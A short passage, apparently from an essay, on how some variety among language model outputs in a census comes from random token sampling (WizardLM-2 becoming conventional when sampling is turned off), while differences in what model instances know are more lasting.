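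Some of today's variety is also temporary. When Parikh turned off the random choice of tokens, WizardLM-2 went from one of the most unusual models in the census to the most conventional. Its variety came from occasionally picking unlikely words, and a company could remove it by changing one setting. Differences in what instances know should last longer, because better training can't give an instance the contents of a document it has never read.
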